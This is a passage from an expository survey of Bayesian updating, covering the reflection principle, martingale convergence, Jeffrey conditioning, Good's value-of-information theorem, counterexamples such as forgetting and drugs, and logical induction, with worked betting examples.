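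The bettor needs to know only the agent's present credences and, tomorrow, whether her credence in Q is 2/3. He doesn't have to understand or predict the change. An agent without an update rule, who escaped Lewis's strategy, can therefore still be vulnerable to this one.

The doctor who expected to be misled is also open to a sure loss, even though her later credences average to her present one. She loses 30 cents for each dollar staked, which is the gap between 0.8 and 0.2 multiplied by her credence of one-half in reaching 0.8. To be certain of profiting from her, a bettor needs tickets on what her credence will be as well as tickets on infection.

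Huttegger treats the loss as a sign that something is wrong with the agent's opinions, as Ramsey did with static Dutch books. The loss doesn't show which opinion is at fault or what she should do about it. If she thinks the hour will distort her judgement, as a drug might, she has no reason to bring her present credence into line with the distorted one. But she cannot consistently violate reflection and also regard the coming change as rational.

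### One update after another

Suppose an agent keeps revising its credence in A indefinitely, with credences P1(A), P2(A), P3(A) and so on over successive days. Reflection naturally extends to require that its present credence in A, given the whole record of its credences up to some day, equal the last credence in the record. The expected value of the next credence, given the record so far, then always equals the latest one. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and Skyrms argues that diachronic coherence requires one. The condition uses the whole record because someone who expects to learn the truth about A and then forget it could satisfy reflection for each single day without their credences forming a martingale.

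Martingales whose values stay between fixed limits, as credences do, converge with probability 1. Skyrms sums this up as "Coherence entails convergence". The result is also the subject of Skyrms's *Convergence in Radical Probabilism*.

An argument by Joseph Doob shows why a coherent agent cannot expect to change its mind back and forth forever. Suppose the agent buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if A is true, always at a price equal to its current credence in A. A trader buys a ticket whenever the credence is at or below 0.4 and sells it back once the credence reaches 0.6. Each completed round earns him at least $0.20, and if trading stops while he still holds a ticket, he loses at most the $0.40 he paid. By the agent's credences, every trade is fair, so his expected profit is zero. His expected gains from completed rounds therefore cannot exceed $0.40, which means the agent must expect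 at most two climbs from 0.4 to 0.6, however long the sequence. The same calculation rules out endless oscillation between any other pair of levels.

The agent's credence in A could converge to 0.5, and even if the limit is near 1, A may still be false. The theorem sets no date by which the agent's credences must settle. It requires only that the agent now be certain they will settle, so they may not in fact do so. Skyrms derives the theorem for an idealized bettor who can make infinitely many bets, which requires a stronger form of the addition law for probabilities. Sandy Zabell recovered a version in which the agent makes only finitely many bets at a time.

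### Jeffrey conditioning

Many changes of belief are opaque in one part and transparent in another. On Tuesday the doctor sees the patient's test strip in a badly lit room. It looks positive, but she isn't sure, and she could not describe the exact shade. Her credence in a positive test goes from 0.32 to 0.70. How she arrived at 0.70 is a black box. What the new figure means for infection is not, because she still thinks that a positive test would make infection 75 per cent likely and a negative one about 9 per cent likely. Her new credence in infection should therefore be

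0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.09 ≈ 0.55.

This is Jeffrey conditioning. For a partition E₁, E₂ and so on,

P2(H) = Σ P2(Eᵢ) × P1(H given Eᵢ).

Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one of the Eᵢ gets credence 1.

The rule assumes that the glimpse affected her other opinions only through the test result, and Skyrms's coherence argument for the rule depends on this assumption. Suppose a laboratory will settle on Wednesday whether the strip was positive, and the doctor will learn nothing else by then. Her credence in infection will then be 0.75 if the strip was positive and 0.09 if it was not. Her Tuesday credence must equal the expected value of these, which is again about 0.55 because she is 70 per cent confident on Tuesday that the strip is positive. If she also noticed on Tuesday that the patient was shivering, her Wednesday credences might be different and the argument would not apply.

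Without some such restriction on the partition, Jeffrey's formula excludes almost nothing. Skyrms points out that with finitely many possibilities, every change of belief fits the formula if each cell of the partition contains a single possibility. The formula also leaves the new credences in the cells unconstrained. An agent might expect its credence in A to be 0.99 at even-numbered times and 0.01 at odd-numbered ones, and never change its credences conditional on A or on its negation. Every step is a correct Jeffrey shift, but a bettor can buy a $1 ticket on A from the agent for $0.01 at each odd time and sell it back for $0.99 at the next even time, earning $0.98 a round. The martingale property rules out this pattern because it constrains the agent's expectations about the shift itself, whereas Jeffrey conditioning governs only how a shift spreads to other propositions.

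Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence describes the same kind of change by the strength of the evidence instead of the credence it produces. The doctor might judge that a positive strip would be five times as likely as a negative one to look the way this one did. She then multiplies her old odds of a positive test, 0.32 to 0.68 or about 0.47, by five. This gives odds of about 2.35, which correspond to a credence of 0.70. It is as if she had conditioned on an imaginary proposition, "the strip looked like that".

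The two descriptions give different results when she takes a second look. If one look moves her to 0.70 and another moves her to 0.40, her final credence depends on which came last. If the looks instead multiply her odds by ratios of 5 and 1/2, the combined ratio is 2.5 in either order, and she ends at about 0.54. A ratio also separates what she saw from what she already believed, so two people with different starting credences could agree on it.

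### Is it worth looking before deciding?

Reflection can also be justified without a bettor. People usually think it is better to learn more before deciding, at least if the information is free. In 1967, I. J. Good published a short proof that a coherent agent who plans to condition must agree.

Suppose the doctor can give a drug that is worth 3 units if the patient is infected and costs 7 units if he is not. At credence p its expected value is 3p − 7(1 − p) = 10p − 7, so it is worth giving only if p is above 0.7. Withholding the drug is worth 0. The value of choosing the better option at credence p is therefore

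V(p) = max(0, 10p − 7).

At a credence of 0.5, she withholds the drug, with an expected value of 0. If she first spends a free hour with her colleague, she expects her credence to become 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. At 0.8 she would give the drug, with an expected value of 1, and at 0.2 she would withhold it. The hour is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 units to her, although she does not know what the colleague will say.

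The general proof uses the shape of V. For each action, expected value is a straight line in p, and V follows whichever line is highest. A curve built in this way is convex, which means that a line drawn between two points on it never passes below it. Jensen's inequality says that for any convex function the average of the values is at least the value at the average, so

E[V(P2)] ≥ V(E[P2]) = V(P1).

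The equality is the martingale property. Learning has strictly positive expected value when it might lead her to choose differently.

Reflection is needed when the doctor values the hour on Monday, using her Monday credences. She can assign the drug an expected value of 1 in the case where she reaches 0.8 only if she now thinks that infection would be 80 per cent likely in that case. The doctor who expected to be misled thinks it would be 20 per cent likely, so for her the drug has an expected value of 10 × 0.2 − 7 = −5. She has a one-half chance of reaching 0.8, so the hour has an expected value of −2.5, and she would prefer to avoid it. The martingale property alone therefore does not guarantee the value of learning.

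Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces the history of the result. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, including a case like the doctor's, in which the new information changes the probability of the relevant fact without settling it. Paul Graves extended Good's theorem to Jeffrey conditioning, treating the possible later credences as if they were the results of an experiment. Skyrms then dropped the partition and kept only a form of reflection, which he took to express the agent's confidence that the coming change is a learning experience. The converse also has support. *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) derives a martingale principle, for finite probability spaces, from the condition that learning does not foreseeably lead to harmful decisions. (Huttegger uses "martingale" for the stronger condition that this report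 calls reflection.)

These theorems assume that the agent expects to choose well after learning, and that learning does not change the available actions or their results. Skyrms illustrates a failure of the second assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it works. The theorem also depends on how the agent values actions. It fails in Jeffrey's own decision theory, which evaluates an act by what the agent would expect on learning that he had done it.

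In Newcomb's problem, a tester has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. Suppose she lets you look inside first, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. If you follow Jeffrey's theory, you foresee that after looking you would take both the box and the $1,000, whatever you saw. Taking both would be a sign that the box is empty, so you refuse the free look.

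### Making the best use of a later credence

Huttegger's 2013 paper derives reflection from accuracy. He treats the agent's later credence in A as an estimate of A's truth value, and begins with the same squared measure of error as before. He then compares taking that credence at face value with every other estimate that depends only on it, such as one that replaces every 0.8 with 0.6.

An agent with present credences P1 minimizes the error it expects from its later credence P2(A) by replacing each possible value a with P1(A given P2(A) = a). If reflection holds, this replacement changes nothing, because the later credence is already the best estimate based on its value alone. If reflection fails for some value that the agent thinks possible, the agent expects its later credence to be less accurate than the replacement, which requires no further information.

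The doctor who expected to be misled can check this by calculating her expected squared error. She now thinks that if her later credence is 0.8, infection will be 20 per cent likely. Keeping the 0.8 would then give an expected squared error of 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.52, while replacing it with 0.2 would give 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. The figures for a later credence of 0.2 are the same by symmetry. Staying at 0.5 and ignoring the hour would give 0.25. Adopting the later credence is therefore worse than not updating, but it still contains useful information, which she can use by subtracting it from 1.

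The argument resembles Greaves and Wallace's case for conditioning, except that the later credence takes the place of an experimental result. Huttegger extends it beyond squared error to a family of measures called Bregman distances. Under mild technical conditions, these are the measures by which an agent's expectation is always its best single estimate of a quantity. *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) carries the arguments from coherence and the value of information over to measure theory, the general mathematics of probability needed for continuous quantities.

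### An agent with no opinion about its later credences

All these arguments start from what the agent now thinks about its later credences. Huttegger states explicitly that each possibility the agent distinguishes must settle what its later credence would be, and that the agent must already grasp propositions about that credence. Many agents will not meet this requirement. A doctor may never have asked where an argument will lead her, and a simple learning program may be unable to represent its own future outputs. For such an agent, P1(A given P2(A) = a) has no value, so the agent cannot violate reflection.

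Very little constraint remains if we look only at the credences before and after a single change. Diaconis and Zabell showed in 1982 that, with finitely many possibilities, any such change could have come from conditioning on some proposition, perhaps one the agent has no words for, provided only that no possibility goes from zero credence to a positive one.

The first patient's doctor meets this requirement, although her credence in infection fell from 0.30 to 0.10 after a positive test. Suppose she noticed something on Tuesday that was certain to occur if the test was positive and the patient was not infected, had a 1 in 27 chance of occurring if the test was positive and he was infected, and could not occur if the test was negative. Conditioning on it would multiply 0.08 by 1 and 0.24 by 1/27, and rescaling the results gives exactly her Tuesday credences of 0.90 that he was not infected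 and 0.10 that he was. Her two sets of credences therefore cannot show that she updated incorrectly without the further claim that she learned only the test result.

The constraint is stronger if we know which later credences are possible, even if we don't know how probable each one is. If the doctor is at 0.5 now and will be at either 0.6 or 0.9 tomorrow, a bettor can buy a ticket from her today for $0.50 and sell it back tomorrow for at least $0.60. So her present credence must lie within the range of her possible later ones. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) develops this condition into the General Reflection Principle, which also applies to people whose opinions are too vague for exact numbers.

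The condition is stricter with several propositions. Suppose her credences in A and B are 0.3 and 0.7 today, and tomorrow they will be either both 0.2 or both 0.8. Each of today's credences lies between its possible later values, but a bettor can still exploit her. He buys a ticket on A from her for $0.30 and sells her one on B for $0.70. Tomorrow the two tickets will have the same price, so he can reverse both trades at no net cost and keep $0.40. She can avoid such a guaranteed loss only if her present credences are a weighted average of the possible later sets of credences, with the same weights for every proposition. Skyrms derives this from a theorem in finance about when traders can make a riskless profit, and calls it the fundamental requirement of diachronic coherence.

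Huttegger (2024) proves that this averaging condition holds exactly when the possible changes could all have come from conditioning on the members of some partition. The agent need not be able to express the members of that partition. He applies the result to an automaton imagined by Skyrms. Its engineer cannot describe the shifts in its probabilities as conditioning, but the machine may be conditioning in its internal code. This is possible only if its present probabilities are an average of those it might move to.

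Huttegger regards the condition as necessary but not sufficient for rational learning. The propositions in the partition may be mathematical artefacts that correspond to nothing the agent observed. The doctor's possible later credences of 0.2 and 0.8 average to 0.5 even if the patient is usually healthy when the doctor arrives at 0.8.

It also matters who knows which later credences are possible. Van Fraassen describes a weather forecaster who announces one evening that the chance of rain is 50 per cent. Someone else works out from his data and training manual that, whatever comes in overnight, his procedures will take the morning forecast below 20 per cent. The forecaster may not have noticed this. Van Fraassen, who by 1995 no longer wished to rely on Dutch books, argues that the procedures are still defective, because a professional's evening forecast is supposed to be the best available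 estimate of the morning one. This standard applies to a method of forming opinions, so it can apply to a system that has no view of its own future.

Such a standard is harder to defend when it uses the observer's probabilities as well as his list of possibilities. Suppose a language model assigns A a probability of 0.5. A researcher runs many copies and finds that nine in ten assign 0.9 after reasoning and the rest assign 0.1. The average after reasoning is 0.82, so he can expect to profit by buying a ticket at 0.5 and selling it after the model has reasoned. But he will lose money one time in ten, when he sells at 0.1, and he is using information that the model may not have. The model also meets the averaging condition, because 0.5 is the equally weighted average of 0.9 and 0.1.

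If the model has no credences about where its reasoning will lead, the researcher has found a predictable drift but no conflict among the model's credences. If the model adopted the researcher's frequencies as its own credences, its credence of 0.5 would violate the martingale property. Asking the model to forecast its later answer may reveal credences about where its reasoning will lead, or it may produce a number unrelated to anything else the model does.

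## When is an agent right to distrust its future beliefs?

Reflection and the martingale property apply to an agent's later credence no matter what produces it. This makes them useful for black-box updates but also open to counterexamples, because some things that change people's minds have little to do with the truth.

### A drug, ten drinks and a forgotten dinner

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples to Reflection into six types. One comes from Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*. A drug named LSQ gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it before tomorrow, you can work out that your credence tomorrow will be 0.99, and Reflection requires you to have the same credence today. But being about to take LSQ is no evidence that you can fly, because the drug produces that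 credence whether or not you can.

Maher gets the same result without an imaginary drug. A driver is sure that he can't drive safely after ten drinks, and that after ten drinks he would be certain he could. His credence that he will be safe, given that he will later be certain of it, is about 0, while reflection requires 1. If he knows that he will have ten drinks tonight, reflection requires him to be certain now that he will be safe to drive. Alcohol impairs both his driving and his ability to notice the impairment, so his later certainty will be unjustified.

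*Two principles of Bayesian epistemology* (Talbott, 1991) gives an example in which you should not defer to your future credence, even though you reason well throughout. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will eventually forget what you ate tonight. You will still remember that you have spaghetti at 10 per cent of your dinners, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 0.10. That credence will be reasonable given the evidence you have left, but it gives you no reason now to doubt that you are eating spaghetti. Reflection fails here because you lose evidence, so restricting it to people who expect to go on reasoning well does not fix it.

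Frank Arntzenius describes a case in which you lose certainty without forgetting anything. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. The coin sends you through the mountains, and while you are there you are certain of your route. When you arrive, your memories will be genuine, but you would have the same ones if you had gone by sea, so your credence in the mountain route will fall to 1/2.

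Maher argues that anyone who insists the driver should obey reflection anyway would also have to take mind-altering drugs for profit. Suppose you can bet on a fair coin, winning $1 if you call it correctly and losing $2 if you don't. You decline, because the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.50. Now suppose a free, harmless drug would make you certain of one result, which you think is equally likely to be heads or tails. Reflection requires you to believe now that whichever result you become certain of will be correct. You should therefore expect to win $1 by taking the drug and betting, even though you would be betting at random.

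Van Fraassen also defended reflection without appealing to bets. He took a credence to be a kind of commitment, and thought that people of integrity stand behind their commitments, including those they have yet to make. Someone who says "even if I promised to marry you, I might not do it" undermines her own promise. Maher accepts that credences are commitments, but he compares distrusting one's future credences to saying that one would be foolish to make the promise. The driver expects to act on the credences he will have tonight, but he does not endorse them now.

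### One bettor against two people

The diner who is certain to forget can also lose money. Suppose his credence that he is eating spaghetti is 0.95, since he cannot rule out linguine. During dinner, a bettor sells him a $1 ticket on spaghetti for $0.95, then buys it back for $0.10 once he has forgotten. The diner loses $0.85, and the bettor doesn't need to know anything the diner doesn't.

Christensen argues that such a loss need not reveal any irrationality, because two people who disagree can be exploited in the same way. Suppose a wife has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and her husband has a credence of 0.4. A bettor buys a $1 ticket on rain from the husband for $0.40 and sells one to the wife for $0.70. If the couple share their money, they lose $0.30 whether or not it rains. They may know each other's credences and see the loss coming, yet nobody would conclude that spouses must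 have the same credences. Christensen sees no reason to judge the same bets differently when the wife's earlier self takes the husband's place. On his view, changing from one belief to its opposite is no more inconsistent than two people holding opposite beliefs.

Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* turns this comparison into a general thesis. A time-slice is a person at one moment. Hedden holds that, for judging rationality, the relation between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from the relation between time-slices of different people. Sarah Moss has defended a similar view. One motive for the view is that it is hard to say who counts as the same person over time. If someone split into two people, for example, it would be hard to say which of them her old credences should bind. The other motive is a moderate internalism, roughly the view that what you ought to believe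 depends on what is available to you from your own perspective. Once the diner has forgotten his meal, his old credence of 0.95 is no longer available to him.

The thesis conflicts with conditioning as a norm that ties today's credences to yesterday's. Briggs replies that inference and planning would be impossible without some coherence between a person's earlier and later selves. A doctor who orders a test on Monday relies on interpreting the result on Tuesday roughly as she would now. Hedden could answer that the doctor is only predicting what she will think on Tuesday, as she might predict a colleague's opinion. But she can also decide how she will respond to the test, which she cannot do for a colleague.

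The time-slice thesis poses less of a problem for Reflection than for conditioning, because Reflection relates two of the agent's current opinions, one about A and one about its later credence in A. A defender of the thesis can accept that an agent should often defer to its later credence, provided the reason is better information and not being the same person. Spohn (2023) similarly argues that an agent should treat its later self as an expert when that self has gathered evidence. But people also forget, grow tired and fall under the influence of drugs and prejudice, and for such unfavourable changes Spohn proposes a separate, backward-looking principle.

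### Incoherence or self-doubt?

If the betting argument gives the wrong answer about the diner, Lewis's argument for conditioning may fail too, since it has the same form. Briggs tries to save Lewis's argument by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. It is incoherent to believe both that it is raining and that it is not, since the two beliefs cannot both be true, but it is not incoherent to believe that one *holds* both beliefs, because people sometimes do hold contradictory beliefs. An agent who violates reflection suspects that she will respond badly to evidence, and she may be right.

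Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt by taking the bets that an agent's actual credences lead her to accept and working out what they would pay in other possibilities, including ones where her credences would have been different. She is incoherent if the bets lose in all of these possibilities, and merely self-doubting if they lose only in those where she would have accepted them.

For example, suppose that in the earlier Dutch strategy for reflection, the agent's credence in the proposition Q does not move to 2/3, so she makes only the first two trades and loses $1. If her credence had moved to 2/3 and Q had been false, those two trades would have gained her $3. Her new credence would also have led her to make a third trade, at a loss, but the test excludes that trade because her actual credences do not support it, so she passes.

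An agent who plans not to condition fails the test, given Lewis's assumption that whatever she learns is true. For example, once she learns that a laboratory result was negative, only possibilities with a negative result remain, and the bets she has made lose in all of them.

Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, shows that a small change to the diner's case overturns the result. In her version, the diner only suspects that he will forget, but he will know his later credence, perhaps because somebody will offer him a bet on what he ate and his response will reveal it. His later credence is then part of his evidence, so the test excludes possibilities in which it is different. His bets lose in every possibility that remains, so the test classifies him as incoherent, even though learning his own credence could hardly have made him so.

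Briggs was willing to accept this verdict, arguing that a coherent agent must be certain that she will condition, and that doing so by luck is not enough. Mahtani thinks this standard is too high. She imagines a spectator at a chess match who hears from a master that one player can force mate in two moves. The spectator could work out which player it is, but instead she guesses, correctly. The spectator may be lazy or even irrational, but she is not obviously incoherent. Mahtani concludes that the betting arguments for conditioning and reflection either both succeed or both fail.

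Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, agrees that Briggs's test fails but separates the arguments differently. The strategy against the non-reflecting agent requires the bettor to know whether the agent's later credence is 2/3. If it is, but he thinks it isn't, he will not offer the third trade, and she will be $3 ahead if Q is false. Briggs asks us to imagine this outcome, but Rescorla thinks it might really happen. We also can't assume that the agent knows her own credences. A defence lawyer, for example, may have a high credence that his client is guilty but convince himself that it is low.

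Rescorla proves that once mistakes of this kind count as possible outcomes, an agent with coherent credences who conditions on whatever she becomes certain of is safe from a sure loss, whether or not she satisfies reflection. An agent with a different update rule can still be exploited. The proof leaves out memory loss, so it does not directly cover a diner who forgets, but it shows that violating reflection is not enough to guarantee a loss. Rescorla takes no position on whether the argument for conditioning succeeds.

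An agent that does not know its own credences may still be able to infer them from its actions. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) considers an agent who will learn the result of a coin toss if it lands heads, but will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Her credence in heads today is 0.5, but the expected value of her credence tomorrow is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This violates Reflection, which requires the two to be equal. After tails, she can stay at 0.5 only if she does not know her own credence, since otherwise she could infer tails from the fact that she is still unsure. But if she has to post prices for bets, and knows that her prices always match her credences, she can infer tails when she sees herself post a price of $0.50. Either she corrects her credence and the violation disappears, or a bettor can exploit it. Zollman and Dorst conclude that a lasting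 violation of this kind requires an unreliable link between credence and action as well as poor self-knowledge.

### Correcting for a foreseen distortion

None of this tells the diner what to make of his later credence. Briggs's corrected version of reflection does. It is

P1(A given P2(A) = a) = a − D_a,

where D_a is the amount by which the agent expects a later credence of a to be too high, compared with the credence that her evidence at that time would support by her present lights. If she expects it to be too low, D_a is negative.

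Suppose the diner's credence that he ate spaghetti might fall to 0.10 either because he forgets his meal or because he learns that the kitchen served mostly linguine that night.

| What happens later | Present credence that it will happen | Later credence in spaghetti | Present credence in spaghetti if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| He forgets the meal | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| He remembers, and learns about the linguine | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
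| He remembers, and learns nothing about linguine | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

If his credence falls to 0.10, there is a 90 per cent chance that he has forgotten, since 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.9. A credence of 0.10 is too low by 0.85 if he has forgotten, and correct if he has learned about the linguine. So D_a is 0.9 × (−0.85) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.765, and his present credence in spaghetti, given that his later credence will be 0.10, should be 0.10 + 0.765 = 0.865. He should lower his credence slightly when he learns that it will fall, because the fall might result from real evidence. In Briggs's simpler treatment, no later evidence could justify a credence of 0.10, so the fall is no evidence about what he had for dinner.

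The martingale property fails in this case too. His present credence is 0.95, but the expected value of his later credence is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.97, or about 0.80. He can foresee that his confidence will fall on average, but he would be wrong to lower it now. The gap between the two values is his credence that he will forget multiplied by the resulting error, 0.18 × 0.85, which is about 0.15.

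Briggs's formula follows from the laws of probability, so no coherent agent can violate it. Like Bayes' theorem, it lets an agent calculate a credence that is hard to judge directly by using others that are easier to judge. The correction is zero if the agent is certain that she will condition and that her evidence will be true. Briggs proves that such an agent must satisfy reflection if she also knows her own credences, her possible evidence forms a partition, and she is certain that conditioning is the right rule.

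The correction can be zero even when the agent expects to make mistakes. Suppose she thinks that a later credence of 0.6 is as likely to be an overreaction to evidence that supports 0.5 as an underreaction to evidence that supports 0.7. She should then accept the 0.6 without correction. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe a character, Rational Joe, who expects his errors to balance in this way. Briggs regards his agreement with reflection as partly luck, because it results from his not knowing how he will go wrong.

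An agent may discount its future doubts only if it has some reason to think they will be mistaken. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that if the scientist expects the contrary evidence to be true and not misleading, and expects to respond to it properly, she should lower her credence today rather than wait for it to arrive, because the fact that such evidence is probably coming already counts against the hypothesis.

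It is harder to say what an agent should do when the change will affect its standards. Briggs imagines an agnostic considering a doctorate at a university where the professors think people may choose their beliefs. The agnostic has a credence of 0.9 that studying there would make her believe in God. She should discount that later belief if she thinks the university would corrupt her judgement, but defer to it if she thinks she would learn to notice evidence she now misses. She might also expect some of both. A language model facing further training would have to make a similar assessment, if it has any view of the matter.

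### Does "learning" just mean satisfying reflection?

Skyrms answers the counterexamples by restricting reflection to changes the agent regards as learning. The driver does not think ten drinks will teach him anything about his driving, so his violation of reflection comes from justified distrust of his future beliefs. Maher turns this into a definition, on which an agent regards a possible change as a learning experience if and only if the agent satisfies reflection for it.

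One advantage of the definition is that it does not depend on what causes the change in belief. Suppose a magician, Persi, knows nothing about how a coin will land but is eloquent enough to convince you he does. You would not learn the result by talking to him, even though testimony is usually a good source of knowledge. But if you thought a genie would make the coin match whatever a drug led you to believe, taking the drug would be a way of learning the result. The definition also covers pure thought. You may not know the square root of 289 but expect that enough thought would make you confident of some number, and that the number would be right.

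As Maher recognizes, the definition makes reflection useless as a requirement. If reflection applies only to changes that the agent regards as learning, and regarding a change as learning just means satisfying reflection, then nobody can violate it. If it applies to changes with certain causes, such as testimony, then Persi is a counterexample. Jeffrey proposed limiting reflection to "reasonable" changes, but "reasonable" needs a definition too. A reasonable change cannot mean one that would be rational to undergo. If a superior being gave eternal bliss to everyone who was certain that pigs can fly, you might rationally take a pill that made you certain of it, but the pill would not be evidence about pigs.

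The circularity is real if the agent's credences are the only sign of what it regards as learning, but there are usually other signs. The doctor who spends an hour with her colleague to learn more about the patient treats the hour as a source of information. If she also thinks that infection is only 20 per cent likely given that she ends the hour with a credence of 0.8 in it, her credences conflict with her reason for going. Briggs's conditions provide another independent standard, since they define a trustworthy change by how the agent will respond to evidence, without reference to reflection. But they require a list of the possible evidence, which an agent facing a black-box update does not have.

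Maher applies the requirement to whether an agent should choose to undergo a change, rather than to what it believes about the change. He proves that, other things being equal, choosing a change that violates reflection never has a higher expected value than choosing one that satisfies it. This assumes, among other things, that the choice matters only through its effect on later decisions and that the alternative would teach the agent at least as much. The drug that makes you certain about a coin fails this standard because it leads you to accept a bet that you now value at −$0.50.

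The qualification matters when Persi is more reliable. Suppose his answer has a 0.9 chance of being right, but you know that talking to him would make you certain of it. You violate reflection, because your current credence in his answer is 0.9, not 1. If you have no better source, talking to him is still better than not, even though it will make you overconfident, because the resulting bet has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70.

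### Trusting a process

Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of AI, interprets radical probabilism to mean that an agent has some idea of a sound process for forming beliefs and trusts what that process will produce, rather than whatever it happens to believe next. For example, a program might trust the results of its own code but not whatever its computer displays tomorrow, since a cosmic ray could corrupt the calculation. Demski concedes that this interpretation does not follow from the axioms, which allow an agent to regard almost anything as sound, including LSQ, as long as its other credences fit.

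Combining this idea with Briggs's correction gives a qualified form of reflection. Let T be the proposition that the change of belief comes from a process the agent trusts. The requirement is then

P1(A given P2(A) = a and T) = a.

For the diner, T is the proposition that he will not forget his meal. If he doesn't forget, a later credence of 0.10 means that he has learned about the linguine, and he should accept it. If he doesn't know whether he will forget, he averages over the two cases and gets 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.865, as before. The martingale property also holds given T, since his present credence in spaghetti and the expected value of his later credence are then both 0.95.

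This requirement constrains an agent only if T describes the process and not its result. Otherwise, the agent could dismiss any unwelcome change as untrustworthy after the event and never violate the requirement. The doctor can describe T before her hour with her colleague, even though she cannot predict his arguments. She might decide not to trust the outcome if he has hidden part of the patient's record or if she is too tired to follow him. If she trusts a conversation without those faults, then her current credence in infection, conditional on having such a conversation and ending at 0.7, should be 0.7.

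## Can a reasoner with limited computing power trust its later beliefs?

The doctor cannot foresee how an hour with her colleague will end, partly because she doesn't know what he will say. A computer program that runs a calculation overnight receives nothing from outside, and its code and starting state already determine what it will believe in the morning. Yet even if it has a complete copy of both, it may have no faster way to find out what it will believe than to run the calculation.

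*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of being unsure what a known program will output. We may not have seen its input, which could be the result of a coin toss. Or we may know the input but not have worked through the steps, as when the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. We can work out the digit by thinking alone, but not how the coin landed. Uncertainty of the second kind is called logical uncertainty, although Demski, in *Seeking Collaborators*, thinks "computational uncertainty" would have been a clearer name.

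Conditioning cannot describe how this uncertainty shrinks. Someone who factors 8,051 seems to learn E, that 83 × 97 = 8,051. But E is a truth of arithmetic, so a coherent agent already had credence 1 in it, and P(H | E) = P(H) for any claim H. Hacking and others proposed relaxing coherence so that an agent's credences need only respect the logical relationships it has proved. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this leaves open what the credences should be before a proof is found. A theory of limited reasoners should explain, for example, why 0.4 was a sensible credence that 8,051 is prime for someone who had tried only a few small divisors.

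### Why the usual Dutch book asks too much

That credence of 0.4 exposes its holder to a sure loss, like any credence strictly between 0 and 1 in a logical truth or falsehood. The philosopher Ellery Eells concluded in 1990 that an agent would have to know every logical truth to be safe from such losses.

The same problem affects bets on later beliefs. Suppose a program now has a credence of 0.5 in A, and its code will raise that credence to 0.9 by tomorrow. A bettor with a faster machine runs a copy of the code tonight, buys a ticket on A for $0.50 and sells it back tomorrow for $0.90. The same code run from the same start reaches the same number in every logically possible outcome, so his profit is guaranteed under the classical definition. Under that definition, any program that changes its credence by calculation alone is open to a Dutch strategy, however well it reasons.

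The earlier defence limited the bettor to information the agent also has. That does not help here, because the bettor needs only the code, which the agent may have too. The classical theory assumes that anyone who has the code knows everything that follows from it. To exclude this bettor, we have to limit his computation as well as his information.

### Proofs, prices and traders

Logical induction, developed by Garrabrant and colleagues, builds this limit into its definition. On each day n, the reasoner assigns every sentence φ of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, a number P_n(φ) between 0 and 1. This number is both its credence in φ and the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. A separate program, the deductive process, searches for proofs and publishes a growing list of theorems. A good reasoner should assign high prices to many theorems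 long before they appear on the list.

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy sets how many tickets to buy or sell given the prices so far, including that day's. The trader must compute the strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so it cannot jump from buying to selling at an exact threshold.

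To define beating the market, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every "world" that the theorems published so far have not ruled out. A world marks each sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". It need not respect arithmetic, because a limited reasoner cannot check that. A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, across all days and all the worlds remaining on each day, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

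Suppose a ticket pays $1 if 8,051 is composite. A reasoner prices the ticket at $0.60 every day, and a trader buys one a day. The proof that 8,051 is composite appears on day 10. After nine days, the trader has spent $5.40 and could lose all of it. On day 10 it has spent $6, but its ten tickets are worth $10 in every world consistent with the proof, and each further ticket adds $0.40 to its gain. Because the trader can gain without limit while risking at most $5.40, the reasoner is not a logical inductor. If the reasoner corrected its price after a thousand days, the trader's gain would stop at $400, and the mistake would not violate the criterion.

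A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. It might buy ten tickets on one sentence at $0.20 each and ten on another at $0.30 each, spending $5. Once the deductive process proves that at least one of the two sentences is true, the tickets are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even if neither sentence is ever proved individually.

A reasoner that meets the criterion must learn patterns. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. Let φ_n be the statement that its output for input n is 0, 1 or 2. The deductive process can confirm φ_n only by running the program, which may take until long after day n. But if P_n(φ_n) kept falling below 0.95, a trader could wait for each ticket to pay out before buying the next, and gain at least $0.05 a round forever. So P_n(φ_n) must approach 1. Where no efficient method finds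 a pattern, the inductor's prices approach the observed frequency. For example, if late digits of π are hard to predict, its credence that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 0.1.

### How to construct an inductor

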